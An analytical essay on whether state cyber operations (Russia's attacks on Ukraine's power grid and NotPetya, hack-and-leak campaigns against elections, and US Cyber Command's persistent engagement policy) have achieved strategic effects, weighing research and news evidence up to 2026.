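The first power cut shows why the hackers' long effort had little effect. In May 2014 they used a Portuguese university's server to email employees of Ukrainian energy companies an attachment about Ukraine's railways, and somebody opened it. The hackers needed about five months to get from the office computers to the systems that control equipment, and another 14 to learn how to operate them. On December 23, 2015, they disconnected about 30 substations, cutting power to less than 1 percent of Ukrainians, and flooded the companies' phone lines with calls. Ninety minutes later they deleted the data on the companies' computers to delay repairs. The staff switched to manual control and restored power within six hours.

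A year later the hackers tried a more ambitious program, which could have physically damaged equipment in Kyiv. They cut off 202.9 megawatts, which might supply 600,000 Ukrainian homes, but did so shortly before midnight, when most people were asleep. The destructive part failed because the equipment read network addresses in reverse order and the hackers hadn't noticed. The operators had learned from 2015 and restored power much faster. Maschmeyer found no sign that the group used the same tools again, as one might expect if these attacks had been practice for something worse, and he doubts that anyone would spend years on a weapon only to reveal it in a test.

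NotPetya did far more damage. The hackers broke into the company that made M.E.Doc, a popular Ukrainian accounting program. The company's update server had not been updated since 2013. They hid their code in an update to the program and activated it on June 27, 2017. It spread by itself to 65 countries, including Russia, where it hit the state oil company Rosneft. A book review in Lawfare puts the worldwide damage at an estimated $10 billion, most of it unintended. The United States sanctioned Russian military intelligence in response and later charged six of its officers. The harm to Russia's own economy was limited, according to an analysis by the Irregular Warfare Initiative.

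Maschmeyer concludes that, of five famous operations, only NotPetya measurably shifted the balance of power. These five cases don't rule out some combined harm from hundreds of lesser operations. But if the whole campaign had seriously weakened Ukraine, the effect should be visible in the country's condition, whichever operations caused it.

### Did years of disruption weaken Ukraine?

NotPetya's worst-case cost to Ukraine was $560 million, or 0.5 percent of its annual output. The Loop's *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks* calls this manageable, which seems right for the country, though not for every company that lost its files. Ukraine's economy grew by 2 to 4 percent each year from 2016 to 2019. It had shrunk by more than 15 percent over 2014 and 2015, mainly because of the fighting in the east and the loss of Crimea, and it shrank by more than a quarter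 in 2022 after the full invasion.

Even an attack like NotPetya every year would not necessarily have put Ukraine's economy into decline. Suppose each attack cost 0.5 percent of that year's output and companies fully recovered before the next one. Ukraine would lose about 5 percent of a year's output over a decade, but its economy would be no further behind in the tenth year than in the first. The annual loss would grow only if some of the damage lasted, for example if foreign companies decided that Ukraine was too dangerous to invest in. Some analysts thought NotPetya was meant to scare them off. If so, there is little sign in the growth figures that it worked.

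The effect on trust in the government is harder to judge. In a 2018 Gallup poll, only 9 percent of Ukrainians said they had confidence in their national government, but corruption, poverty and a war in the east are more plausible reasons than hacking. Only a few local outlets covered the 2015 power cut, and none put it on the front page. Wilde (2024), in *Russia's Countervalue Cyber Approach*, cites surveys in which cyberattacks on civilian services made people angry rather than anxious and didn't reduce their trust in the state's ability to protect them. Those surveys took place in the United States, Britain and Israel, so they are only indirect evidence about Ukraine.

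Russia failed to stop Ukraine from aligning with the West. Ukraine's agreement with the EU came fully into force on September 1, 2017, about two months after NotPetya. In 2019 Ukraine wrote the goal of joining the EU and NATO into its constitution, and in 2022 it became a candidate for EU membership.

Wilde goes further and argues that the attacks backfired by uniting Ukrainians, bringing in Western help and pushing the country to become a model of digital government. He compares them to bombing campaigns against civilians, which have usually made people angry rather than willing to give in. It is easy to believe that defenses improved, since the power companies recovered faster the second time. But the attacks' effect on national unity can't be separated from that of the land war, and losing Crimea was reason enough for Ukrainians to turn against Russia.

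### What the invasion implies

An article in Lawfare argues that Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 because its earlier methods had failed to stop the country's pro-Western course. The invasion is fair evidence that the campaign had fallen short, because a government that was getting what it wanted without a war would have had less reason to start such a large one.

Russia invaded Ukraine after hacking, trade pressure, propaganda and a proxy war in the east had together failed, so the invasion isn't evidence about hacking alone. It also doesn't prove that disruption had no effect. Vladimir Putin seems to have expected a quick victory, and he may have invaded because he believed that years of pressure had badly weakened the country. He would have been wrong, but we can't tell from the decision to invade whether he thought the pressure had worked or failed.

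The persistence theorists' idea of agreed competition partly assumes that campaigns short of armed conflict already bring worthwhile gains. Such campaigns gained Russia little in Ukraine, and it invaded. The theorists could reasonably say that this fits their reasoning, but it means that the restraint they describe depends on how much the campaigns achieve.

### What the thief keeps and the victim repairs

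Binance said that it had refilled its customers' accounts by November 13, using its own money and insurance funds. This repaired most of the harm to customers but took nothing back from North Korea. By contrast, when Ukrainian engineers restored the power, they ended both the harm and Russia's gain, because Russia's only gain was the blackout itself.

Undoing a theft of money requires taking the money back, as US investigators partly did by freezing the Binance coins, but a disruption ends once the victim recovers. Victims want to recover and usually get better at it. Russia took more than a year and a half to prepare each of its attacks on Ukraine's power grid, and Ukraine had recovered from the first almost a year before the second.

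Cardon and Harry's warning that disruption can use up an attacker's access applies to the attack on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile phone company. In late 2023 Russian military intelligence had long-standing access to Kyivstar's network and could have kept spying from inside it. Instead, the agency knocked the network offline, jeopardizing that access, and Kyivstar restored service within days. Wilde suspects that the agency mainly wanted to be seen contributing to the war.

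The best argument for disruption is that its effects don't always have to last. Six hours without electricity would matter much more during the first six hours of an invasion, which is why hidden access to infrastructure worries governments that have never suffered a serious blackout. Russia tried something like this in February 2022, when it disrupted the Viasat satellite network as its troops crossed the border, probably to interfere with Ukrainian military communications. A Ukrainian official later said the attack didn't have a huge impact on those communications. *There Is No Cyber 'Shock and Awe'*, which Maschmeyer co-wrote for War on the Rocks, reports that earlier hacking had no discernible effect on the fighting in eastern Ukraine.

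## What hack-and-leak operations have done to politics

In a hack-and-leak operation, spies publish stolen documents to affect politics, rather than keeping them secret as they usually do. Maschmeyer thinks hackers struggle to manipulate another country's politics partly because they have to reach a very large audience. But newspapers and television can reach that audience for them by covering the leak.

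### How a leak is supposed to change a vote

A hack-and-leak operation against an election has five steps, and each can fail:

1. **Theft:** hackers copy private documents. They may not get in, or may find nothing embarrassing.
2. **Release:** they publish the documents or give them to someone who will. If they do it too early, voters forget, and if they do it too late, nobody has time to read anything.
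3. **Coverage:** journalists report what the documents contain. They may find them dull, or decide that the theft is the better story.
4. **Attention:** voters hear about it. They may be busy with something else.
5. **Votes:** some people change their vote or stay home. Many of those most shocked by a candidate's emails were never going to vote for that candidate.

If each step had an 80 percent chance of working once the earlier ones had worked, the whole operation would succeed about a third of the time. Some effects need fewer steps. For example, a party official may resign as soon as journalists report an embarrassing email. Changing an election result benefits the attacker only if the winner does something the attacker wants.

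### The 2016 leaks, from theft to release

The best-documented case is Russia's operation against the Democratic Party in 2016. Most of these dates come from the 2019 report by Robert Mueller, the U.S. Justice Department special counsel who investigated it. The GRU is Russia's military intelligence agency.

| Date in 2016 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 10–19 | The GRU sends deceptive emails to Hillary Clinton's campaign staff, including its chairman, John Podesta |
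| April 12–18 | It enters the network of the Democrats' congressional campaign committee, then that of the Democratic National Committee (DNC) |
| April 19 | It registers a website, dcleaks.com |
| May 25–June 1 | It copies thousands of emails from the DNC's mail server |
| June 14–15 | The DNC announces the breach. The next day "Guccifer 2.0", a GRU invention posing as a lone Romanian hacker, starts publishing documents |
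| July 22 | WikiLeaks publishes over 20,000 DNC emails and other documents, three days before the party's convention |
| October 7 | WikiLeaks publishes the first of 33 batches of Podesta's emails. The last comes out on November 7 |
| October 28 | FBI director James Comey tells Congress that the bureau has found new emails that may bear on its investigation of Clinton's private email server |
| November 8 | Donald Trump wins the election |

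The GRU registered its leak site more than a month before it copied the DNC's emails, so it probably planned early on to publish what it stole. It was also lucky that a campaign technician described the phishing email that compromised Podesta's account as "legitimate". He later said he had meant to type "illegitimate".

WikiLeaks, which publishes secret documents, gave the GRU a much larger audience. In June the site told Guccifer 2.0 that new material would have "a much higher impact" if WikiLeaks released it. In July it asked for anything about Clinton before the convention, where it expected her to win over supporters of her defeated rival, Bernie Sanders. The GRU also sought smaller audiences, sending one candidate for Congress documents about an opponent and giving a Florida political blogger about 2.5 gigabytes of data on the state.

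### Resignations and coverage

The emails released in July showed DNC staff disparaging Sanders when they were supposed to be neutral. Two days after the release, the committee's chair, Debbie Wasserman Schultz, announced her resignation. The DNC apologized to Sanders, and three more senior officials soon left. In October CNN cut ties with Donna Brazile, a commentator, after a leaked email suggested that she had tipped off Clinton's campaign about a question Clinton would face at a televised event. The leaks almost certainly caused these departures, which followed quickly and had no other obvious cause.

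It's less clear that the July release cost Clinton much support. In a YouGov poll after the leak, six in ten Americans thought she had won the nomination fairly. Her lead over Trump grew to about 7 points after the convention, so the leak didn't prevent the usual rise in the polls, though it may have reduced it.

The October release competed with a much bigger story. According to PolitiFact, WikiLeaks announced it around 4:30 p.m. on October 7, about half an hour after The Washington Post published a recording of Trump bragging about groping women. WikiLeaks then published new batches almost every day, which gave reporters new material until the election.

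### Jamieson's argument that the leaks mattered

*Cyberwar* (2018), by Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who studies political communication at the University of Pennsylvania, makes the most detailed case that Russia's operation changed the result. She summarized it in The Guardian's *How Russia cyber attacks helped Trump to the US presidency* (2018). She thinks it "very likely" that Trump would have lost without Russian help.

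Jamieson first documents how the leaks changed what Americans heard about the candidates. She then compares that change with shifts in the news during earlier campaigns, whose effects on votes researchers had estimated. Trump's victory depended on about 78,000 votes in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and she argues that smaller changes in the news had moved more votes than that in the past.

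There is good evidence that leaks shaped the questions in the 2016 presidential debates. In the second debate, watched by 66.5 million people, the moderator asked Clinton whether it was acceptable for a politician to be "two-faced". The question came from a leaked speech in which Clinton, talking about Abraham Lincoln, said that one needs "both a public and a private position". In the third debate, watched by 71.6 million people, the moderator quoted Clinton's dream of "open trade and open borders" but left out the end of her sentence, which was about green energy. Neither moderator could have quoted these private speeches without the leaks.

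Jamieson also used surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which she directs. The share of people who considered Clinton qualified to be president fell significantly between October 3 and October 20, before Comey's letter. People who had watched either of the last two debates were more likely than others to think that Clinton said different things in public and in private. Those who thought so were less likely to say they would vote for her.

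In *The Effect of Russian Hacking (and Troll Reinforcement) on Press Coverage*, Jamieson adds that the October 7 WikiLeaks release counterbalanced the Trump tape and drew attention away from an official statement that day blaming Russia for the hacking. The first claim is plausible, but the second is harder to establish because the tape alone could have drawn attention away from the statement.

### Why nobody can isolate the effect on votes

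People who watch a presidential debate already differ from people who don't, and they see the whole debate, including the other candidate's attacks. Two questions based on leaks therefore can't explain all of the difference between viewers and non-viewers.

The polls don't clearly show the damage either. The Daily Dot, which says the leaks badly hurt Clinton, reports that she led by seven points on October 17, ten days after the Podesta releases began. Her lead had grown since the start of the month, presumably because of the tape and Trump's weak debate performances, though it might have grown more without the leaks. Harry Enten of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight found that the share of Americans who considered her honest stayed at around 30 percent through October, and he called the evidence that WikiLeaks hurt her circumstantial.

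Her lead shrank late in the month, and the main rival explanation is Comey's letter. Nate Silver, FiveThirtyEight's founder, later wrote that the letter had soon halved her lead and probably cost her the election. At the time, Fortune (2016) noted that the change in Silver's forecast was consistent with an effect from the letter but didn't prove one. A committee of American pollsters reported in 2017 that her support had begun to slip on about October 24, before the letter. The leaks could explain that earlier slip, but so could the large increases in health insurance premiums that the government announced on the 24th.

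Search data has a similar problem. According to the Daily Dot, Americans paid more attention to WikiLeaks than to the FBI's investigation for nearly all of October, until Comey's letter briefly reversed the order. But Mother Jones' *Google Searches for Hillary’s Emails Peaked After Comey’s Letter* (2017) shows that searches for Clinton's emails were highest after the letter. The FBI was investigating the server Clinton had used as secretary of state, which was unrelated to the Russian hacking, but many voters probably didn't separate the two email stories.

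Researchers who counted news coverage often couldn't separate the leaks from the story about Clinton's email server. Duncan Watts and David Rothschild reported in the Columbia Journalism Review that major outlets had published about 65,000 sentences on Clinton's email scandals, including both the server and the leaks, and 40,000 on all of Trump's scandals combined.

The small margin makes Jamieson's case more plausible but harder to prove. Nearly 14 million people voted in the three deciding states. If about one in 360 of them had switched from Trump to Clinton in the right places, she would have won, so even a tiny effect from the leaks could have decided the election. But detecting a change that small would take two random polls of more than 200,000 people each, and the polls still couldn't show what had caused it.

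A margin that small also means that any of several factors could have decided the election, including the leaks, the letter and Clinton's neglect of Wisconsin. Princeton Election Consortium's *The Comey effect* adds complacency, since polls had led journalists to assume that Clinton would win.

Jamieson compares 2016 with the 2000 and 2008 elections, where her research found that an imbalance in messages can move voters. But the comparison is of limited use, because Thomas Patterson of Harvard found that coverage of Trump in the 2016 general election was even more negative than coverage of Clinton. The leaks may still have helped Trump by making the news less unfavorable to him by comparison, but it's hard to say how much.

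Partisanship also limits the effect of any leak. The Nation's *Here's Why the #PodestaLeaks Aren't Having Much Impact* argued before the election that people would read the emails as confirming what they already thought of Clinton. YouGov's *Turnaround in public opinion on latest Wikileaks* (2016) found that Americans tended to approve of the release of Podesta's emails, but approval doesn't show that the leak changed their votes. The Nation's argument probably holds for most voters, but it holds less well for those who decided in the last week. In Wisconsin, those voters chose Trump by a wide margin.

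The leaks certainly led to resignations, hostile debate questions and weeks of coverage. They probably lost Clinton some votes, since a month of bad news tends to hurt a candidate. The available evidence can't establish whether they lost her the presidency, because nearly every voter was exposed to the same national news, leaving no comparable group that never heard about the leaks.

### What the study of Russian Twitter accounts found

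People sometimes cite the null result in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) as evidence that Russian interference had no effect in 2016. The study examined fake accounts run by the Internet Research Agency, a company separate from the GRU. The researchers surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again before the election, and collected the posts that appeared in the users' feeds.

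One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of exposures to Russian posts, and strong Republicans saw about nine times as many as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average user could see about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

Eady and colleagues then checked whether people exposed to more Russian posts changed their views or votes more than others. They found no meaningful relationship. They estimated that the posts reduced support for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from a reduction of 1.15 points to an increase of 0.78. The result is good evidence against a large effect among Twitter users, but it doesn't prove there was no effect, because exposure wasn't assigned at random.

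Eady and colleagues point out that their study provides little evidence about the leaks. Their method compares people who saw many Russian posts with people who saw few or none. But the leaks reached voters mainly through ordinary news, which appeared in the same feeds about 25 times as often as the Russian posts. A voter who never saw a Russian post could still have heard about the leaks in the two debates.

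### The Macron leaks of 2017

On the evening of May 5, 2017, two days before France's presidential vote, someone posted online thousands of emails and other files from Emmanuel Macron's campaign. Macron won with 66 percent of the vote, somewhat above his share in the final polls. In 2020 the United States charged GRU officers with hacking offenses, including an operation against his party, and in 2025 the French government also blamed the GRU.

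The operation failed for several reasons. French law bans campaigning from midnight on the Friday before the vote, so Macron's rivals had only a few hours to use the documents. Just before the deadline, his campaign said the hackers had mixed false documents with real ones. The campaign had also planted fake files to waste the hackers' time, which made everything in the leak harder to trust. The election commission asked the media not to report the contents, and leading newspapers waited until after the vote.

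The leak got attention online, but largely from people who could not vote in France. *Disinformation and Social Bot Operations* (2017) analyzed about 17 million Twitter posts from the last days of the campaign and found that the users who engaged with the leak were mostly foreigners who already had an interest in far-right American politics.

French restraint probably helped limit the leak's effect, but the files also contained no major scandal, and Macron won by about 10 million votes. Even a leak with a hundred times the effect needed to change the 2016 US result might not have stopped him.

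### Iran and the Trump campaign in 2024

In the summer of 2024, someone calling himself "Robert" offered internal documents from Trump's campaign to Politico, The New York Times and The Washington Post. One was a 271-page file on the weaknesses of JD Vance, Trump's running mate. All three declined to publish the documents and reported on the hack instead. US agencies blamed Iran, and in September prosecutors charged three members of its Revolutionary Guards.

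The hackers also emailed excerpts to people connected with Joe Biden's campaign, and the FBI found no sign that any of them replied. In late September the independent journalist Ken Klippenstein published the Vance file. People argued briefly over whether the social network X should have suspended his account for sharing it, but the file's contents got little coverage, and Trump won in November.

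Many journalists came to regret how they covered the 2016 leaks. In a PBS interview in 2018, Jamieson said that the press had lost track of the fact that its material came from the Russians. By 2021, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, newsrooms were advising reporters to be cautious with such leaks. In 2024, editors treated the source of the leak as the main story.

But the two cases differ in other ways. The Vance file was mostly public information, and Politico said the documents' origin was more newsworthy than their contents. The Iranian hackers also approached editors privately, so an editor could decline the file with less fear that a competitor would immediately report it. WikiLeaks, by contrast, had put the Democrats' emails in a searchable public archive. If someone publishes more damaging emails that way, newsrooms probably won't all ignore them, and social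 media users certainly won't.

### Leaks in 2026

Recent leaks show that the effect of a leak depends heavily on the country and on what the hackers want. In September 2026 a group called CikLeak said it had hacked Russia's Central Election Commission. Antoniuk (2026), in *Hackers claim breach of Russian election systems days before parliamentary vote*, reports that the group gave internal documents to Important Stories, an independent Russian outlet, which authenticated them. The hackers said they wanted to show how officials could manipulate results. They seem to have succeeded in stealing and releasing the documents, but publicity had little chance of changing the election's outcome because the Kremlin controls Russia's main television channels and decides who may run for office.

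In November, hackers published files belonging to John Mark Dougan, an American in Russia who is widely considered the architect of the Russian disinformation campaign Storm-1516. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"* (Hock, 2026) reports that the files confirm a Russian think tank with government ties paid for his work. The leak may help researchers and prosecutors even if it does not influence any votes.

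The Iran-linked group Handala used a leak as a threat. On December 6, 2026, it published family photos and purported identity documents of the daughter of Gadi Eisenkot, an Israeli party leader, and threatened her life. Inquisitr's *Iran-linked hackers threaten Gadi Eisenkot's daughter, leak family photos* (2026) notes that Eisenkot's mandate to form a government was due to expire that day. The documents exposed no wrongdoing. They served mainly to frighten Eisenkot by showing that the group could find his family, so the leak was closer to coercion than to the leaks of 2016.

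### Do the effects of leaks add up?

The effects of hack-and-leak operations probably accumulate within one election campaign. DFRLab's *#ElectionWatch* (2018) argues that an operation that keeps making one side look bad for long enough will almost certainly change how many votes each side gets, though perhaps only slightly. The Podesta emails, released in 33 batches, fit this description better than the Macron leak, which came out all at once.

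Persuasion also fades quickly. In a 2006 experiment with television advertisements for the governor of Texas, Alan Gerber and colleagues found a large effect on voters that mostly disappeared within about a week. If leaks work similarly, the July release had little direct effect on votes in November. Daily releases could still sustain the effect for as long as they continued.

An election can turn a temporary effect into a lasting one. Voters annoyed by an email on election day may forget it within weeks, but the winner stays in office for four years. A well-timed leak in a close race can therefore have a large effect without a long build-up.

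There is much less evidence that leaks add up from one election to the next. Matishak (2026), in *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*, quotes Senator Mark Warner as saying that Russia has spread disinformation against Democrats in every election cycle since 2016. That shows persistence, but no later Russian leak is known to have affected American politics as much as the first. Campaigns and newsrooms learned from 2016, which made the method harder to repeat.

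Hack-and-leak operations might increase distrust over time even if their effects on votes don't accumulate. Eady and colleagues suggest that foreign campaigns can succeed by provoking a domestic reaction, and Americans argued about Russian interference for years after 2016. Russia may have gained from those arguments, but Americans had many reasons of their own to distrust each other, including Trump's false claim that he had won the 2020 election.

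Russia's gain from a Trump victory was also uncertain at first. The Obama administration expelled 35 Russian officials over the interference, and in 2017 Congress voted almost unanimously to tighten sanctions on Russia and to limit Trump's power to lift them.

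## Whether persistent engagement has changed adversaries' behavior

The Obama administration responded to Russia's 2016 interference after the fact, with expulsions and sanctions. In 2018 US Cyber Command adopted persistent engagement, a policy of contesting foreign hackers continuously, preferably before they did harm. The policy's first eight years are the closest thing to a test of the persistence theorists' advice.

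### How the theory became policy

In spring 2018, Cyber Command set out its new approach in a short paper, *Achieve and Maintain Cyberspace Superiority*. The command promised to "defend forward" as close as possible to where an adversary's activity begins. This meant American operators would watch hackers on foreign networks, and sometimes interfere with them, before they reached American computers. The Pentagon adopted the idea in its strategy that September and applied it explicitly to activity below the level of armed conflict.

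The command also got more freedom to act. Under a 2012 directive, agencies had to consult one another at length before a significant cyber operation. The first Trump administration replaced that directive in 2018 so that commanders could operate more freely (Cooper and Chertoff, 2026, *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*). That year, Congress also authorized the military to respond in foreign cyberspace to sustained campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran.

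A third part of the practice is the "hunt forward" mission, in which another government invites an American team to search its networks for intruders. General Joshua Rudd, the head of Cyber Command, told the Senate in April that its teams had deployed more than a hundred times to over 30 countries. Rudd (2026), in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, counts more than two dozen such missions in 2025. The teams often publish samples of the malicious code they find so that security companies can block it. These missions carry much less risk of a clash than breaking into a rival's computers, because the network's owner has asked for help.

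### The Internet Research Agency and TrickBot

On November 6, 2018, the day of the US midterm elections, Cyber Command cut off the internet access of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian company that had run fake American accounts in 2016. The Washington Post reported the operation three months later, and Donald Trump confirmed in 2020 that he had authorized it. The outage lasted a day or so, while Americans were counting votes, and the agency's staff complained about it to their system administrators. Cyber Command had also sent messages to individual Russian operatives to let them know it had identified them. A Russian news site tied to the agency said the attack had damaged a server in its office and wiped others it rented abroad, but called the operation a failure.

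The operation kept the agency quiet when Cyber Command wanted, but most Americans had already decided how to vote by election day. Thomas Rid, the skeptic who wrote *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, told the Post that such an attack was a pinprick, more annoying than deterring in the long run. The agency's people kept working. In 2020 Facebook removed accounts that promoted Peace Data, a fake left-wing news site. People with links to the agency ran the site and had hired real American freelancers to write for it.

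The second operation was against TrickBot, a network of more than a million infected computers run by Russian-speaking criminals, who used it to steal bank passwords and install ransomware. US officials worried that someone would lock up election offices' computers just before the 2020 vote. On September 22 the infected machines received a new instruction that gave their own address as that of the criminals' server, so they tried to contact themselves instead of the criminals. This happened again on October 1, and somebody also filled the criminals' database with millions of fake victims. The Post reported on October 9 that Cyber Command was responsible.

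Microsoft separately got a court order against TrickBot's servers, and said on October 20 that it had disabled 94 percent of them. No major ransomware attack disrupted the election. But in late October the FBI warned that criminals using TrickBot and related programs posed an imminent threat to American hospitals, and the gang kept TrickBot running until early 2022. Officials had told the Post that they didn't expect to destroy the network permanently.

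The victims of both operations recovered, as Ukraine did after Russia's attacks on its power grid. A short disruption could still be worthwhile around an election, but it does much less against a state that steals designs all year round.

### What advocates can point to

The advocates' best evidence is the lack of escalation. When the policy began, critics warned that rivals would hit back harder each time until a cyber dispute became a war. No American operation is known to have led to anything like that. Fischerkeller and Harknett predicted this with their idea of agreed competition.

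However, Moscow would not fight a war over a company of internet trolls or a criminal gang. Healey and Snyder imagine a much harsher operation, with the United States disrupting the network at the headquarters of Chinese intelligence. If Cyber Command has done anything like that, it has kept it secret. The public record therefore shows that limited operations are fairly safe, but offers little evidence about more aggressive ones.

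Advocates can also point out that both parties have kept the policy. Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* reports that the Biden administration's 2023 defense strategy embraced defending forward. Military commanders like it too. *Pentagon cyber chief* (Otto, 2026) reports that Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's senior civilian for cyber policy, gets far more requests for cyber operations than the force can meet. This suggests that the people who see the classified results find the operations useful, though it doesn't prove that they work.

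Finally, advocates point to a list of disruptions. General Paul Nakasone, then the head of Cyber Command, told the Senate in 2021 that the command had carried out more than two dozen operations to protect the 2020 election. American intelligence agencies concluded that Russia had tried to influence that election but, unlike in 2016, had not persistently tried to break into election systems. Cyber Command's operations may be part of the reason, but state officials had also spent four years improving their defenses, which may have helped. Russia may also have thought that spreading stories about Joe Biden was more worthwhile.

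### Healey and Snyder's objections

Healey and Snyder complain that Cyber Command's reports to Congress list dozens of activities "but no actual victories". Rudd's statement fits that description fairly well. He counts missions and partner companies and says hunting forward constrains adversaries, but he gives no figure for attacks prevented or hackers who gave up.

After eight years of persistent engagement, Healey and Snyder see no obvious reduction in hostile activity, and they think the consequences of cyber campaigns keep getting worse even though defenses have improved. They don't count attacks, but the best-known cases support their view. Russia's SolarWinds intrusion, China's Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, and most of North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts came after 2018. FireEye, a private company, discovered the SolarWinds intrusion in December 2020 because the hackers had broken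 into its systems too. Rudd himself told the Senate that China was still trying to "burrow into" American infrastructure. *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 Council on Foreign Relations report by Ferren, Segal and Doshi, likewise concludes that the United States has neither the defenses nor the credible deterrent to deal with Chinese hacking.

Their second objection is that the policy has no criteria for success, which Healey has complained about since 2018. Without them, supporters can treat a fall in attacks as evidence that the policy works and a rise as a reason for the military to do more of it.

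Persistence theorists judge the strategy by whether it prevents strategic losses, but Cyber Command promised more than that in 2018, when it said that it would clarify which behavior was acceptable and "improve the security and stability of cyberspace." It is fair to hold the command to that promise and to look at how its rivals behave.

Healey and Snyder's third objection is about stability. In a stable system, a disturbance sets off a reaction that cancels it, as when a room gets cold and the thermostat turns on the heating. Persistent engagement is supposed to work similarly. A state that goes too far meets resistance, and in time both sides learn where the limits are.

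The closest model in game theory is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It won a computer tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in 1980. But players in the tournament knew which game they were playing and what counted as cheating, and rival states don't. According to American intelligence agencies, Vladimir Putin interfered in the 2016 election partly because he believed that the United States was behind the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore money, and the exposure of doping by Russian athletes. He may have thought he was retaliating, while Americans thought he had started it.

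Governments also send mixed signals. The US military might regard a Chinese intrusion as ordinary spying and leave it alone, while the Justice Department charges the hackers and American spies continue their own intrusions. Officials in Beijing would find it hard to tell which Chinese action had caused offense.

These are good reasons to doubt that states will learn the rules by hacking each other. They are weaker evidence that the hacking will escalate out of control, because that hasn't happened in about three decades of cyber conflict.

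### Balanced competition and competition for dominance

The danger of persistent engagement may depend on what each side wants from it. In what Healey and Snyder call balanced competition, each side wants to get as much out of cyberspace as it can, but neither tries nor expects to control it. In a competition for dominance, both sides still hold back from war, but each hopes to become strong enough to impose its own rules.

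Two taxi companies in a small town might both be content with a decent living. Neither slashes the other's tires, because that would bring in the police, and they don't need to discuss it. If each instead wants to be the only company left, the loser will go out of business, so both will take bigger risks to avoid losing. They would then benefit much more from an agreement not to slash tires, but they would trust each other less to keep it.

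Past contests for dominance ended in different ways. In 1898 Britain and France both claimed Fashoda, a fort on the upper Nile, and France backed down without a fight. The great powers got through several crises between 1905 and 1913, but the 1914 crisis led to a world war.

Healey and Snyder argue that cyber persistence theory assumes something like balanced competition, while American leaders increasingly talk about dominance. Sutton has said that the United States "must dominate the cyber domain". Kirsten Davies wrote in November of a chance to "dominate the cyber landscape for generations to come". Starks (2026) reports in *Kirsten Davies to become national cyber director nominee* that she will be Trump's pick to coordinate federal cyber policy. Healey and Snyder also note that Rudd comes from special operations, where people are quicker to act than in the intelligence agencies that produced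 his predecessors.

Slogans and careers are weak evidence of what a military command does. The ambition isn't new either, since Cyber Command's 2018 paper had "superiority" in its title. But rivals can read these statements, and a Chinese official who takes them literally has a reason to prepare for a struggle that China must not lose, whatever American operators intend.

### The fall in Chinese commercial espionage

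One of the steepest known drops in hostile cyber activity happened before persistent engagement existed. In the early 2010s, Chinese hackers were stealing from American companies on a huge scale. The Obama administration raised the subject with Beijing at every level, charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014, and signaled in the summer of 2015 that it was preparing sanctions. That September, with sanctions possibly imminent, Xi Jinping visited Washington and reached an understanding with Obama that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies.

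Healey and Snyder note that FireEye and American officials not inclined to be generous confirmed the drop in theft. This looks like successful coercion, because the demand was clear, the penalty was believable, and China could avoid it by doing something it could accept.

But FireEye's own study found that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the understanding. Xi was reorganizing the armed forces and cracking down on corruption at the time, and may have wanted to stop officers from hacking for private profit. Some of the theft probably just became harder to detect. The understanding also didn't cover ordinary espionage, so it would have allowed the theft of personnel records from the US government.

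The improvement didn't last, either. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency and one of the people Healey and Snyder cite for the decline, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so China had less to lose by annoying Washington.

Political pressure therefore probably reduced one kind of hacking for two or three years. There is no comparable drop that persistent engagement could explain. But commercial theft was unusually easy to bargain over, because China could give up some of it and keep spying on governments. Persuading China to give up its access to American infrastructure would be much harder, because that access could matter in a war over Taiwan.

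### What would have happened without the policy

Healey and Snyder are right that hostile activity hasn't visibly fallen, but this alone doesn't show that persistent engagement failed. Suppose that foreign states ran 100 serious campaigns against the United States in 2018 and 150 in 2026. The same increase could mean that the policy prevented 50 campaigns, if those states would otherwise have run 200 in 2026, or that it provoked ten, if they would otherwise have run 140.

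There are good reasons to think that hacking would have increased anyway. Cryptocurrency exchanges came to hold far more money, Russia invaded Ukraine, and relations between the United States and China got worse. The United States has also been at war with Iran this year, and Defense One describes an apparently extensive Iran-linked campaign to get into American water systems. Defenders have also become better at noticing intruders, which raises the number of known attacks even if the actual number stays the same.

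The best comparison I know of is between Ukraine's state railway and its border police. In late 2021 an American team went to Ukraine to look for hidden Russian malware. According to the Financial Times, it found and removed a program at the railway that could have disabled the computers. Trains carried nearly a million people to safety in the first ten days of the invasion. Similar malware at the border police went undetected, and computers at a crossing into Romania stopped working while refugees were waiting. One pair of cases can't prove much, and the railway might have coped without its computers, but the comparison is still decent evidence that hunting for intruders can prevent harm.

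Researchers could make the same comparison on a larger scale, because American teams have visited more than 30 countries at different times. They could check whether a country suffered fewer successful attacks after a visit than similar countries not yet visited. Governments tend to ask for help when they already suspect an intruder, so researchers would have to account for that.

The case for operations inside adversaries' own networks is weaker. These operations have interrupted particular groups for days or weeks and may have prevented some attacks that outsiders will never hear about. But there is no good public evidence that they have made any government less willing to hack the United States, and neither the theorists nor Cyber Command has published a comparison that would show it.

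### US policy in 2026

The Trump administration has responded to the lack of visible progress by promising to do more. On March 6 the White House released a national cyber strategy only a few pages long. In it, the administration promised to act "swiftly, deliberately, and proactively" against cyber threats and not to confine its responses to cyberspace, according to GovCon Wire. The second promise is closer to deterrence than to persistent engagement, because it threatens hackers' governments with punishment outside cyberspace.

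Analysts disagree about how new the 2026 US cyber strategy is. The Strategist's *Washington's 2026 cyber strategy normalises offensive operations* calls it an evolution of what Cyber Command has done since 2018, while RUSI's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?* describes the emphasis on striking first as a major departure. The Strategist's reading seems more accurate, since disrupting hackers before they attack was already the point of defending forward, and the administration is mainly more open about it.

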